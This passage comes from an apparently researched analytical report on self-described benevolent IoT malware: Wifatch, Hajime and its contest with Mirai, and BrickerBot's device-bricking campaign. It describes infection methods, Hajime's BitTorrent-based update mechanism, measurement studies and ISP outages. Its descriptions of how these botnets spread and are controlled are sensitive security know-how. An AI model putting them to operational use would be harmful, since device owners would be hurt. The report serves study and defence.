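Within days of Symantec's report, a group calling itself the White Team published Wifatch's source code and a set of questions and answers. The group had told Symantec beforehand. SecurityWeek's *Developers of Mysterious Wifatch Malware Come Forward* reports that Ballano confirmed the code was genuine. The group also signed the published files with the worm's own key, which Softpedia took as proof of authorship. Ballano had thought the code was consistent enough to be one person's work. The group's statement switches between "I" and "we", so it doesn't settle whether he was right.

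The authors said they released the worm for learning, understanding, fun and security, in that order. They called the project "truly altruistic", said they planned nothing malicious and were pleased that Symantec was watching. They had kept quiet until Symantec's report exposed Wifatch, because other malware authors might try to evade it if they knew about it.

The authors also published the code on principle. They admired Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, and had quoted him in their code. They took from him the view that an ethical program must have a free licence and ask before acting. Releasing the code under a free licence met the first requirement, but they admitted that this left them "only half way there".

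Wifatch's authors withheld the signing key, the code that infected devices, parts of the command system and the scripts for assembling a working copy from the files they published. Softpedia also lists the collection of passwords as withheld, and reports that the missing parts might appear once they were no longer relevant, "to protect the innocent". Withholding them was sensible, since a complete release would have made it easier for somebody else to build a malicious version. As a result, readers of the published files could see how Wifatch cleaned a device but not everything its authors could make it do.

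Wifatch's authors said they felt bad about using other people's resources, but thought the benefits should outweigh this. They argued that Wifatch saved the bandwidth other malware would have used for scanning and the electricity illicit bitcoin mining would have used. They also said it prevented thefts of money and passwords, and spared devices the restarts and interruptions caused by overheating. The argument is plausible for a router already full of malware, but weaker for an uninfected router with a bad password, where the savings were hypothetical. The authors gave no figures, and they counted prevented restarts as a benefit even though Wifatch made Dahua recorders restart every week.

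Wifatch's developers said that owners could trust them not to do evil, but that this was "of no help" because somebody might steal the key or, more likely, a bug might let anybody in. To the question of whether owners *should* trust them, they replied, "Of course not, you should secure your device."

Symantec's Ballano gave much the same warning in Dark Reading (2015), saying that people should still treat Wifatch as malware because it entered devices without consent and contained back doors that somebody could later misuse. The signatures reduced the risk of misuse but did not remove it. The White Team accepted the risk and argued that it was comparatively small, since Wifatch infected only devices with no protection at all, which anyone could already log in to with a well-known password.

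This argument is good for a single router, because replacing a password everybody knows with a key that one group holds makes the router safer, even if the group is careless. It is weaker for the network as a whole. A criminal who wanted tens of thousands of routers would normally have to find them, break in and fight off competitors, but one who stole the White Team's key would have got them all at once, with much of the competing malware already removed.

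### Notice in place of consent

Wifatch left a message, which was the nearest its developers came to asking permission. An early version said that Telnet had been closed to prevent further infection, and advised the reader to disable it, change the passwords or update the firmware, the device's built-in software. The message also briefly included Stallman's appeal to any NSA and FBI agents reading his email, until the developers decided this was "a bit silly". They revised the message after Symantec's report to explain themselves better.

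*Benevolent malware?* (Wanner, 2016) reproduces a later version of the message. It named Wifatch, said the worm was not meant to damage the device or invade the owner's privacy, and gave the address of the source code. It also said that a restart would remove the software, but that an unsecured device would soon be infected again, by Wifatch or something worse.

This was far more honest than Welchia, which had disguised its services as parts of Windows. An owner who read the message would have known what had happened, why, and how to undo it. But hardly any owner could have read it, because it appeared only to someone who connected to the device by Telnet. Hilt and colleagues observe that home users rarely log in to their routers, and may not be able to, since the router often belongs to the internet provider. The most likely readers were security researchers and other intruders. Wanner came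 across the message while looking for a device infected with Mirai, a malicious worm.

Even owners who read the advice could not always follow it. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a policy researcher in Berlin, told The Christian Science Monitor that some routers had been on sale for years without receiving a security update. Changing the password was easier, but the newspaper cited a survey by the security company Tripwire in which 46 per cent of consumers and 30 per cent of technology professionals had not changed the factory password.

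The message also gave owners no simple way to refuse. Restarting the device removed Wifatch only until it next got in, so an owner who wanted to keep it out had to secure the device. That is easy for someone who knows how, but Wifatch was meant for the devices of people who didn't. Telling owners afterwards, as AntibIoTic, a later research design, is also meant to do, gives them a chance to object but doesn't show that they would have agreed. Most owners of devices infected by Wifatch probably never learned about it.

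The message also made it harder to identify infected devices. The greeting that a device normally shows to anyone connecting by Telnet often reveals its type, but IoTPOT reported that as Wifatch spread, it became difficult to tell from the greetings what kinds of device were infected. This would probably have made it harder to warn the manufacturers.

### How long the repair lasted

Wifatch ran in a device's working memory, so a restart removed it but generally left the weak password in place. After each restart, Wifatch had to reinfect the router before other malware did. The scanning therefore had to continue for as long as people used the devices. Researchers later measured the effect of such restarts on Hajime's network.

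Leaving so little behind did benefit owners. If Wifatch had permanently changed a router's password, the repair would have lasted, but the owner might have been locked out for good. Wifatch's authors presented removal by restart as a reassurance, which it was for anyone who objected to the worm.

It is also unclear how well Wifatch cleaned devices while it was running. IoTPOT still saw many attacks from devices infected with Wifatch, and concluded that its ability to disinfect was limited. That may be correct, particularly if the devices had malware that Wifatch did not recognise. But some of the attacks may have been Wifatch's own attempts to spread, since it tried passwords over Telnet, which looks like an attack in honeypot data. Others could have come from infected cameras behind a disinfected router, because a router and its cameras normally share one internet address.

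### Lizard Squad and after

In February 2016 the White Team announced a plan to take devices away from Lizard Squad, a group that had knocked the PlayStation and Xbox networks offline and was now selling attacks from its own botnet. Reports put that botnet at 120,000 to 200,000 devices, based on Lizard Squad's own figures. Many of the devices the White Team hoped to clean were too small to hold Wifatch, so it proposed to use most of its 60,000 infected devices to connect to them and disinfect them remotely. This meant using one household's router to alter a stranger's, again without asking either owner.

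Nobody seems to have reported whether the plan went ahead. Softpedia saw signs of concern in the mocking emails that Lizard Squad's administrator sent to the White Team, but this is weak evidence that the botnet lost any devices.

It is unclear how Wifatch ended. Wanner found it still running on a device in November 2016, more than a year after its authors came forward. They may have sent it a command to stop, or it may have died out as owners restarted their devices and other worms infected them before Wifatch could return.

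There is no record of an attack by Wifatch's network or of an outage it caused. Symantec watched the network for months without seeing anything malicious, and Hilt and colleagues later found no criminal connection or attempt to make money. This is good evidence against large-scale abuse, because victims would have noticed a flood of traffic from tens of thousands of devices. It is much weaker evidence against minor harm, because someone whose router slowed down or whose security recorder kept restarting would have had little reason to suspect a worm and no idea whom to complain to.

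## Hajime against Mirai, from 2016

Hajime is a worm that began spreading among home routers, cameras and video recorders in the autumn of 2016. On each device it infects, it closes some of the ports that other malware uses, and its author claims to be securing the devices. Researchers have measured Hajime much more closely than Welchia or Wifatch, and it competed directly with Mirai, a malicious worm that infected the same kinds of device. It therefore offers the best available evidence on whether a counter-worm can hold back a malicious one.

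Mirai's creators ran a company that offered to protect Minecraft game servers from floods of traffic. They built the botnet in 2016 to create those floods, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*. Mirai infected devices by trying factory passwords over Telnet. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* found that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000. In September, its operators flooded the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime, with more than 600 gigabits of traffic a second. One of the creators published the source code at the end of that month, and other people soon ran their own versions. In October, somebody used the code to attack Dyn, a company that looks up internet names for other firms, and cut users off from Amazon, Twitter and Netflix.

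### Discovery

The publication of Mirai's code prompted the security firm Rapidity Networks to set up honeypots to catch a live copy. On 5 October 2016, one of them recorded an attack that looked like Mirai's but came from a different and more sophisticated program. In the firm's report, *Hajime*, Edwards and Profetis (2016) named the program after the Japanese word for "beginning", because Mirai means "future". A date stored in the worm suggests that its author released it around 26 September, a few days before Mirai's code became public. It therefore probably contains none of that code, although later researchers often call it a variant of Mirai. Edwards and Profetis suspected that the author had imitated Mirai's way of breaking in so that administrators would mistake one worm for the other.

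"Hajime: Analysis of a Decentralized Internet Worm for IoT Devices", published by Rapidity Networks in 2016, did not report any protective function. The only module its researchers had seen Hajime download did nothing except spread the worm. They thought the worm's author would probably sell attacks once the network was large enough, though they allowed that it might be a research project or a hobby.

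By April 2017 Hajime was displaying a message on infected devices about every ten minutes: "Just a white hat, securing some systems." (A white hat is a hacker with good intentions.) Symantec reported that the worm accepted only messages signed with the author's key, so there was little doubt that the worm's author had written it, but the signature didn't prove that the claim was true.

The message was even less useful to owners than Wifatch's. It did not explain what had happened to the device or how to undo it, and it said that contact was closed. Like Wifatch's, it appeared only where few owners would see it. Apart from the message, Hajime hid itself. Edwards and Profetis found that it deleted its own file after starting and ran under the name of an ordinary Telnet program.

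### How Hajime works

Every infected device runs two modules. The core module connects the device to the rest of the network and fetches updates. The attack module scans random addresses and tries to infect the devices it finds. It originally used factory passwords, and later also used exploits for particular models. The author can update each module separately.

The updates travel through BitTorrent, a public file-sharing system whose users download files from one another. To find out who has a particular file, a BitTorrent program consults a directory that is spread across the users' own computers. Each entry has a key, a long number calculated from a description of the file, and lists the addresses of computers that offer it. No company runs the directory, and anyone can join. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, took the worm's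 code apart and described how it used the directory by 2018:

1. At midnight Universal Time, the core module calculates a key from the day's date and the name of a configuration file. Every infected device does the same sum, so they all look in the same place.
2. It looks up that key in BitTorrent's directory and receives a list of other infected devices that have the file.
3. It downloads the file from one of them. The file lists the current version of each module and carries the author's signature.
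4. If the list includes a newer module for the device's type of processor, the core module finds it through the directory too, downloads it and runs it.
5. The device adds its own address to the directory, so that others can download the files from it.

The author only has to give a new file to a few devices, which pass it on to the rest. As with Wifatch, there is no central server for the police to seize.

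As soon as Hajime is running, it blocks four ports. Two of them, 23 and 5358, are for Telnet. Internet providers use the other two, 7547 and 5555, to manage customers' routers remotely, and Mirai's operators began exploiting a flaw in that management system in November 2016. Blocking these two ports keeps Mirai out but may also prevent the provider from reaching the router, which could delay the new firmware needed for a lasting fix.

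Blocking only four ports also left gaps. From March 2018 Hajime entered many routers through their web interfaces, which use other ports, and Herwig and colleagues do not mention it closing any of those. Other malware with the same exploit could presumably have entered the same routers afterwards. Welchia had similarly left web servers open.

### Free testing for the author

Edwards and Profetis published ways to detect Hajime, along with the bugs they had found, some of them serious. Because of a programming mistake, every copy encrypted its traffic with the same key. The worm's files had what looked like a signature field, but the code did not check it. They also described a command that opened a command line on an infected device. Anyone who worked out how copies of that early version communicated could probably have taken control of them.

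The worm's author evidently read the report. Six months later, Symantec found that the author had fixed every bug the report described and that none of the published ways to detect the worm still worked. The author had also adopted the researchers' name for the worm and was signing messages "Hajime Author". Symantec concluded that researchers should be careful about pointing out mistakes in malware, because the information helps its authors more than it helps defenders.

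That advice makes sense for ordinary malware, but Hajime is a harder case. The repairs made it harder for administrators to find and block a program they had never agreed to run, but also for a criminal to take over tens of thousands of devices, which was good for the owners whether or not they wanted Hajime. The worm had been spreading for at least ten days before any outsider knew about these faults. Anyone who tests a worm on other people's routers is relying on the first competent outsider who finds a mistake to be friendly.

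### How many devices

Anyone who understood Hajime's daily lookup could repeat it, and Herwig and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, did so every 16 minutes from 26 January to 31 May 2018. They collected the addresses of all devices that offered the configuration file, and also offered it themselves to record the devices that asked for it. They then contacted each device, exchanged encryption keys with it and disconnected. By this time each copy of the core module created its own key when it started, so the team could count running copies instead of internet addresses. Counting addresses would have undercounted copies in China, where more than three shared each address on average, and overcounted them in Brazil, where a single copy often appeared at more than one address.

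Until late March the team found about 40,000 active copies at any time. On 24 March the author added an exploit for MikroTik routers from a leak of CIA hacking tools. The average count rose from 42,674 in the last hour of that day to 71,026 in the next hour, after the devices had made their midnight lookup. A day later it reached 93,467. On 8 May the author added an exploit for another make of router, ten days after its flaws became public, and within 31 hours the count peaked at 95,746. By 31 May the average had fallen back to 42,042, about where it had been before the first exploit.

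These jumps bear on the old objection that counter-worms arrive after the damage is done. Welchia's author had to start from nothing a week after Blaster, whereas Hajime's author already had 40,000 devices scanning the internet and could turn them all towards a new flaw overnight. This is an advantage of keeping a counter-worm running permanently, though the scanning then never ends. Hajime's author also did not always act quickly, since the CIA tools had been public for about a year.

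The much larger figure often quoted for Hajime, almost 300,000 devices, comes from Securelist's *Hajime, the mysterious evolving botnet*, which the security company Kaspersky published in April 2017. Kaspersky's researchers placed themselves in BitTorrent's directory where nearly every infected device would request the configuration file from them, and they counted 297,499 different hosts over the whole study. This total includes devices that Hajime held for only an hour, and it probably counts a device twice if its provider gave it a new address. Counting the same way, the Maryland team could have reported 5.4 million, the number of addresses it saw in four months.

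Kaspersky also queried the directory for hosts offering the file and found only 15,888. Its researchers trusted this figure less because the directory's replies omitted most of the hosts on the list. To get around this, Herwig and colleagues repeated each request until they saw almost no new addresses. Their count of about 40,000 is the best estimate of how many devices were infected with Hajime at one time, although it leaves out devices they could not contact.

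### How long the protection lasted

About 2,000 copies of Hajime appeared every 20 minutes, and about as many disappeared. At that rate, the number lost in seven hours equalled the size of the network. Over ten days in March 2018, half the copies lasted less than 5.6 hours, and only 18 per cent lasted more than a day.

Restarts erased Hajime, which, like Wifatch, ran only in working memory, but they do not fully explain how long copies lasted. Earlier research had found that home routers restart about once a day in developing countries and about once a month in rich ones, so copies should have lasted longer in the United States than in India or Brazil, but they generally disappeared sooner. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, Griffioen (2022) suspected that malware itself causes many of the restarts, because some strains lasted far longer than others on the same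 provider's network.

However an infection ended, the device usually went back to its factory password and open ports. Griffioen found that devices infected with Mirai and its variants were reinfected an average of 33 hours after a restart, or an hour and a half when the same strain returned. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for Hajime. If its reinfection times were similar, a typical device would have been protected for a few hours at a time, and any worm could have infected it in between.

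On 26 March 2018, two days after adding the MikroTik exploit, Hajime's author gave it persistence on the most common type of processor, so that it would run again after a restart. In a ten-day period in April, the median life of a copy was 6.9 hours, and 24 per cent lasted more than a day. The improvement was only modest, and part of it may have come from the newly infected MikroTik routers, regardless of whether copies on them survived a restart. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, state that Hajime has no persistence. Hajime's author may have withdrawn the feature, or the paper may describe versions for other processors.

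Hajime would have protected devices better if it had survived a reboot, but owners would have lost the easiest way to remove it. Hajime's author controlled tens of thousands of routers, so it was not very reassuring when a configuration file sent out a week later quoted Archimedes' boast that he could move the world with a lever and a place to stand.

### The traffic a protector creates

In October 2016, each of Rapidity Networks' honeypots received 70 to 100 Hajime attacks a day. From this, Edwards and Profetis estimated that there were 260 to 370 billion attempts a day across the internet.

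Hajime's scanning did little visible harm because it was spread over so many addresses. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most devices infected with Mirai scanned at less than 250 bytes a second, and Hajime ran on similar hardware. A machine infected with Welchia sent about 35 times as much. Welchia also concentrated its pings on nearby networks, while Hajime picks addresses at random and skips private ones, so it would not have overloaded a company's internal routers in the same way. There are no reports of an outage caused by Hajime's scanning.

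Herwig and colleagues found a way to count some of the attacks that failed. Both Hajime and Mirai had an exploit for the flaw in the remote management system, which made a device run the attacker's command. Devices without the flaw treated the command as a server name and tried to look it up. No such name existed, so the query went to one of the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's naming system. The team had access to a fifth of the queries that reached one of these servers between November 2016 and April 2018, and could usually tell from the form of the command which worm had sent it. They found 125 million failed attempts, 96.6 per cent of them from Hajime and 3.3 per cent from Mirai.

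The sample can't show that Hajime attacked 29 times as often as Mirai. It covers a single exploit, and Mirai spread mainly by trying passwords over Telnet, which left no trace in these queries. Some devices may have sent several queries after one attack, and others none. The classification is also imperfect. Hajime's scanning for this flaw seems to have stopped by July 2017, yet some queries in its format kept arriving, and the team could not be sure what had produced them.

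The sample does show how much effort a random search wastes. If the root servers share their load evenly, Hajime's failures with this one exploit would total about 65 times what the team saw, or nearly 8 billion. Every one of those attempts went to a device without the flaw, whose owner had nothing to gain. A counter-worm that picks its targets at random cannot avoid this, because attacking a device is its only way to test whether the device has the flaw.

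### One key holder

Nobody has publicly identified Hajime's author. Edwards and Profetis noticed that the dates on the worm's files matched waking hours in Europe. Herwig and colleagues guessed that the author was in the Netherlands, partly because the worm doesn't scan three blocks of addresses, and the only organization with addresses in all three is a Dutch hosting company. The author can open a command line on any infected device at any time, according to Symantec, and can replace the software on all of them.

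When Hajime's author released a new core module, nearly every active copy switched to it soon after the next midnight. New attack modules spread less completely, and some devices kept offering the old version until the next core module update removed it. The author made 50 changes to the configuration file between 18 March and 31 May 2018, after making none for four and a half months.

Welchia's author had no such way to change the worm after releasing it. If Hajime had started crashing some model of camera, its author could have corrected the mistake within a day. But the same update procedure could have turned the whole network to attacking a target overnight, as Herwig and colleagues warned. None of the studies of Hajime records an attack by its network and, as with Wifatch, a large one would have been hard to miss. Even so, that record is little help in predicting what the key holder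 will do next, or what somebody who stole the key would do.

Could anyone else have stopped it? Herwig and colleagues considered several ways and rejected them all:

- Manufacturers could repair every vulnerable device. There are too many makes and too many flaws for this to happen soon.
- BitTorrent programs could refuse to look up Hajime's keys. The author could then tell the worm to use the key of any legitimate file, and the block would make that file unavailable to everybody.
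- Defenders could fill the part of the directory around Hajime's keys with fake participants, so that infected devices never found one another. That means sabotaging a public directory.
- Internet providers could block the addresses of infected devices. Many of those addresses also serve people whose devices are not infected.

Hajime's author had in effect used BitTorrent's users as cover, although they had nothing to do with insecure cameras. There is no record that Hajime damaged BitTorrent, but a recent case shows that using another network in this way can cause problems for its users. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the operators of Kimwolf, a botnet of several million devices, began controlling it through a volunteer-run privacy network called I2P to escape a takedown. At about the same time, I2P's users began reporting disruptions.

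The key holder might also disappear, or decide to end the project. Mozi, a malicious botnet that also uses BitTorrent's directory, is the closest guide to what would happen then. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent it an update that replaced the malware with a program that did nothing on the network. News reports described this as a complete takedown. Nearly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen reported in *MoZombie* an average of about 12,500 infected hosts a day, still spreading the worm through the same old flaws with no sign of anyone in charge. Böck and colleagues had counted about 17,000 before the update. A kill switch with a valid signature had therefore failed to eliminate the worm. Hajime's author could presumably reach almost every active copy with a similar command, but a few copies that missed it would be enough to restart the spread.

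### Did Hajime reduce Mirai?

Mirai declined while Hajime was spreading. Antonakakis and colleagues found that Mirai fell from about 300,000 devices to 100,000 by the end of February 2017. They attributed this at least partly to internet providers, because the largest losses were on particular networks. Mirai lost 98.5 per cent of its devices at Telefónica Colombia, 90 per cent at VNPT in Vietnam and 80 per cent at Claro. A worm that picks addresses at random would not normally remove Mirai from one provider's network but not another's.

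Those three networks account for only about 30 per cent of the total loss, so other causes may have contributed. Data from Kaspersky's honeypot roughly shows where Hajime was active soon afterwards. A fifth of the Hajime attacks on it came from Vietnam, more than from any other country, so Hajime may have taken over some of Mirai's devices there. Just over 2 per cent came from Colombia, where Mirai had suffered its largest loss, so the provider is a much better explanation there.

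The timing also counts against Hajime. Mirai reached its peak of 600,000 devices in late November 2016, seven weeks after Rapidity Networks discovered Hajime. The growth came from the exploit for the remote management system, which Mirai's operators began using on 26 November. Hajime first tried the same exploit on 27 December, and its author did not release it widely until 11 January. Deutsche Telekom had patched its customers' routers long before then. Hajime could move quickly once its author had an exploit ready, but this time the author was a month behind Mirai's operators.

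Hajime's effect on Mirai is also hard to judge because nobody has a good count of Hajime infections for those months. Edwards and Profetis estimated 130,000 to 185,000 infected devices in October 2016, but they got this by dividing the total number of attacks by a guess at how many one device could make. The Maryland team's reliable figures begin a year after Mirai's collapse.

The best argument that Hajime did some good comes from Griffioen's study of competition among Mirai's variants in early 2018. He ran 7,500 honeypots for six weeks and used a weakness in Mirai's random number generator to work out when each device had been infected. By then, 88.5 per cent of new infections were on devices that some malware had infected before, and Griffioen called the contest "largely a zero-sum game". If so, when Hajime held a device, it usually kept Mirai or a variant off it. On one network with more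 than 1,000 infected devices, Hajime's infections also lasted about nine times as long as the average.

Griffioen also found that Mirai was barely sustaining itself. Each infected device led to an average of 1.0033 new infections, and a worm dies out if this number stays below 1. In the mathematical models of competing worms, a small loss of available devices can then determine whether a worm survives. But *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, the published version of the study, concludes that Mirai and its variants would already have died out if their operators had not kept restarting the spread. Operators willing to do that can also replace the devices they lose to Hajime.

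None of this measures how many Mirai infections Hajime prevented. Griffioen's honeypots were poorly suited to measuring it, because he identified infections by a peculiarity in Mirai's probes and so probably missed most of Hajime. Hajime was not among the ten strains he saw on more than 2,000 devices, although the Maryland team was counting about 40,000 active copies at around the same time.

The later study by Böck and colleagues followed Hajime and Mozi for more than eight months. The addresses infected by the two botnets overlapped by only 0.8 per cent. The botnets probably infected different devices, because there was also little overlap in the countries and networks where they were found, though the low figure could also mean that Hajime was keeping Mozi out. Hajime had ten ways of getting in and Mozi had fifteen, with only four in common. Böck and colleagues suggested that each operator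 was avoiding the other's territory to keep devices for itself. An author whose main aim was to protect people from Mozi could have copied its other eleven methods, all public for years, and reached the devices that Mozi was taking.

Griffioen's thesis also describes a way to slow Mirai without entering anyone's device. To save time, Mirai keeps no record of the addresses it has probed, so it accepts answers from machines it never contacted. Griffioen set up a decoy server that sent such answers and then kept the infected devices connected. Mirai tries passwords on only a limited number of connections at once, so a device tied up by the decoy was not attacking others. One server, costing 35 euros a month, tied up 48 per cent of all devices infected with Mirai and cut password attacks on the internet by about half. Simulations suggested that a few thousand decoys could contain the worm entirely.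 The decoys did not repair the devices, but neither did Hajime for most of the time, and the decoys at least produced a measured reduction in attacks.

Hajime probably kept some devices away from Mirai for hours or days at a time. There is no good evidence that it made Mirai noticeably smaller, and the one large decline in Mirai's numbers has better explanations.

### Since then

Symantec was right that worms of this kind lose their repairs at every restart, but wrong to predict in 2017 that Hajime would not last. In 2023, Böck and colleagues reported that it was still among the most popular of what they called Mirai's descendants. Their study appears to be the most recent detailed measurement, so it is unclear how many devices Hajime infects today or whether its author is still paying attention to it.

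Mirai's creators pleaded guilty to computer crimes, but their code is more widespread than ever. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) cites a count of more than 21,000 servers controlling botnets in the second half of 2025, up 24 per cent, mainly because of Mirai's descendants. Two of the largest descendants, Aisuru and Kimwolf, carried out record-breaking attacks in 2025.

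In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had taken down their control servers. Censys found that only 9 per cent of Aisuru's known servers stayed active, but within four months there were more than twice as many as before the operation. These figures are rough because they come from a public database that anyone can contribute to. Kimwolf split into more than 20 competing botnets. According to the network company Nokia, which took part in the takedown, the number of devices available for attacks on a given day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million.

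## BrickerBot and the disabling of insecure devices, 2017

Wifatch and Hajime kept losing devices because each restart erased their repairs. BrickerBot, active from late 2016 to the end of 2017, instead left devices unable to start, or at least unable to reach the internet, which security specialists call bricking. Its author, who used the name Janit0r, claimed to have disabled more than 10 million routers, cameras and other devices.

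### From repair to destruction

The argument for bricking is that an outsider can keep an insecure camera safe for only a few hours at a time but can destroy its software in seconds, and a camera that doesn't start can't join a botnet. This argument holds only for devices that nobody can or will secure. It also assumes that a working camera is worth less to its owner than its removal is worth to everyone else.

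In his farewell statement, *Internet Chemotherapy* (2017), Janit0r described a "non-destructive" project he began in 2015 to clean up internet providers' networks. He turned to sabotage in November 2016, when Mirai's operators began exploiting a flaw in the system that providers use to manage routers. His first attack, on Deutsche Telekom's routers, only deleted their route to the internet, which a restart would presumably have restored.

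Janit0r still described destruction as a last resort in a later interview, which Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices* summarised. He said that BrickerBot had 84 routines for securing devices, and that wiping a device was "Plan B", for those too badly designed to protect. His own account of September 2017 doesn't fit this very well. He claimed to have disabled more than a million cameras and recorders in three weeks, most of them made by Hikvision and Dahua, and complained that so many were still vulnerable months after patches came out. Those patches could have protected the devices, but their owners hadn't installed them.

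### How BrickerBot attacked

The security company Radware discovered BrickerBot in March 2017, when the malware attacked the company's honeypot. Radware's *"BrickerBot" Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* (2017) reports that BrickerBot logged in over Telnet with factory passwords, as Mirai did. It then overwrote the device's storage with random data, deleted its files and cut its internet connection. None of the commands Radware recorded were meant to secure the device first, although Janit0r may already have decided that devices of that type could not be secured.

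Radware's blog post *BrickerBot* describes a test of the commands on a camera that an employee gave up. The camera dropped off the network and stopped responding, and even a factory reset did not fix it. LevelBlue's *BrickerBot mod_plaintext Analysis*, a study of code that Janit0r released in December 2017, found separate instructions for each vulnerable model. If BrickerBot could not wipe a device, it took a less destructive step and restored the factory settings, shut the device down or changed its configuration to force it offline.

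BrickerBot was not a worm, because it copied nothing to its victims and left them unable to attack other devices. Radware noted that the threat would therefore not grow exponentially as Mirai had. The attacks came from machines that Janit0r already controlled. In the first wave, most of these were Ubiquiti wireless devices running outdated remote login software. Janit0r later wrote that he had taken over hundreds of thousands of routers belonging to internet providers, giving him an endless supply of machines to attack from.

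*Deobfuscating BrickerBot* (nyoshimizu, 2018) shows that the released code took its targets from a separate scanning program. The code also waited for incoming Telnet connections and added the devices that made them to its list of targets, much as CRClean was meant to find infected servers in 2001.

Janit0r had gathered his routers with an automated "crawler" that could move through a provider's network from a single router. He thought it too dangerous to publish, so nobody can check whether it ran from the captured routers without his help. The crawler may have resembled a worm, but the destructive part of the project did not spread by itself. Janit0r could therefore end the attacks by no longer launching them, though he could not restore the devices he had wiped.

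### What outsiders recorded

Two versions of BrickerBot reached Radware's honeypot on the evening of 20 March 2017, less than an hour apart. One made 1,895 attack attempts in four days and then stopped. The other hid behind Tor, the network that Wifatch's authors had used, and made more than 333 attempts by early April. Radware's second alert, *BrickerBot* (2017), describes a third version that appeared on 21 April and made 1,118 attempts in 12 hours from no more than 15 machines. A fourth made 90 attempts from one machine the same day.

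These counts are a poor estimate of the number of victims, because a honeypot only imitates a vulnerable device and keeps recording after each attack. Pascal Geenens, who discovered BrickerBot, told CyberScoop that it was unclear how many devices it had damaged.

ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, issued an alert on 12 April and later updated it. *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017) relies on Radware's findings and seems to misreport one of them. Radware had identified the Ubiquiti equipment as the source of the attacks, but the alert describes it as the target. The resulting advice to update Ubiquiti equipment was still useful, since it would have left Janit0r with fewer machines to attack from.

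By his own count, Janit0r had disabled about 200,000 devices by January 2017 and more than 2 million by late April, Silicon UK reported. By December he claimed over 10 million, more than 16 times the number infected with Mirai at its peak.

Nobody could confirm this. LevelBlue thought it an exaggeration because BrickerBot had only reset or shut down many of its targets. It probably attacked them again once their owners had them working, so the 10 million may be a count of attacks rather than devices. LevelBlue also searched for devices displaying Janit0r's manifesto and found only a few thousand, but this is weak evidence because dead devices don't show up in such a search. In *BrickerBot*, a researcher at F5, a security company that had noticed a lull in attacks on such devices, wanted to believe the claims but could only speculate without Janit0r's data.

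Outsiders can sometimes measure how many devices an attack like this destroys. After somebody wiped about 600,000 routers belonging to Windstream, an American internet provider, researchers found a sharp drop in the number of the affected models online, according to CircleID's *Mystery Malware Takes Down 600000 Windstream Routers in Coordinated Attack* (2024). Nobody seems to have published a similar before-and-after count for BrickerBot.

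### The outages at internet providers

In April 2017 thousands of people lost their connections to Sierra Tel, a local provider in California. According to Sierra News Online's *No Personal Data Compromised In Sierra Tel Hack*, the company said attackers had reset one model of Zyxel modem to its factory settings, which left it unable to log in to the network. Customers lined up at the company's offices. Sierra Tel used up its stock of 1,500 modems and tried to order 2,000 more, but the manufacturer could offer only 100. Staff also repaired customers' modems by installing fresh software and blocking the vulnerability.

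In an interview reported in Slashdot's *US ISP Goes Down As Two Malware Families Go To War*, Janit0r said BrickerBot was active on Sierra Tel's network at the time. He added that other malware had just infected the modems and might have caused some of the trouble. There is no independent evidence of how much each contributed.

The outages in India that July were larger and affected two state-owned providers, BSNL and MTNL. Their size is disputed. BSNL said nearly 2,000 modems were affected, according to Millennium Post's *BSNL asks Net users to change password after malware attack* (2017). But The Hindu reported that at least 60,000 had failed in the state of Karnataka alone, in a story that brambedkar59 reposted as *Malware affects 60,000 BSNL broadband modems in Karnataka*. MTNL's chairman estimated that 10,000 customers were affected, according to The Quint's *Over 10K Consumers Affected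 by Malware*. Janit0r later claimed that a few hundred thousand modems were affected across the two companies. The local figures are incomplete, so he could be right, but they add up to only about 70,000.

Neither provider named a culprit. Janit0r claimed responsibility at the time and later explained that he had feared India would blame China, during a period of tension between the two countries. His fear was reasonable, since Bose, in *Was It "BrickerBot"?*, written for an Indian defence think tank, raised the possibility that a hostile state was testing India's networks, although he thought the culprit was likely a vigilante. Bose also reported that some modems were sending users to advertising and pornographic sites. BrickerBot is not known to have done this, so the same modems probably had other malware.

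BSNL told customers to change their passwords, but Loeb (2017), writing for IBM, cited a newspaper report that modems with new passwords were still vulnerable. Staff guided customers through repairs by telephone and visited some at home. Some repaired modems failed again once they were back online. The attacks subsided after both providers restricted access to port 7547, which the remote management system uses.

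### Pressure on providers and manufacturers

Janit0r said he had expected the huge attacks of 2016 to force the industry to improve, and decided to act when they didn't. In India, his sabotage seems to have had the effect he wanted. In April, ICS-CERT had recommended disabling Telnet, but according to Bose, the Indian providers blocked it only after the July outage. They restricted port 7547 within days, which also protected customers whose modems still worked. BSNL was also spending a billion rupees on network security, but it had probably planned this before the attack, because Indian Infrastructure's *Networks of state-run operators witness malware attacks* (2017) reported in August that it had already completed the first half of the programme.

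Janit0r complained that several large providers had endured months of his attacks without fully fixing the problem. He also believed that most providers disguised the outages as faulty updates or network trouble. If so, their customers never learned that the equipment was insecure and had no reason to demand better. He cited Sierra Tel as an honest provider and thought it had received little but criticism for its honesty.

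Manufacturers probably felt even less pressure. A bricked camera looks to its owner like one that has broken, and the owner may buy another from the same company. F5 warned that the replacement might be just as insecure. Nobody seems to have studied what owners bought, so there is no evidence that the new devices were generally safer. Sierra Tel's repaired modems were safer, but only because its staff knew what had happened and fixed the vulnerability.

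Janit0r's two aims also conflicted. He wanted to prevent large attacks and to make manufacturers improve their products, but large attacks were one of the few things that embarrassed manufacturers. According to nyoshimizu, he eventually recognised this and suggested that BrickerBot's success might have made manufacturers complacent.

### Whether attacks fell

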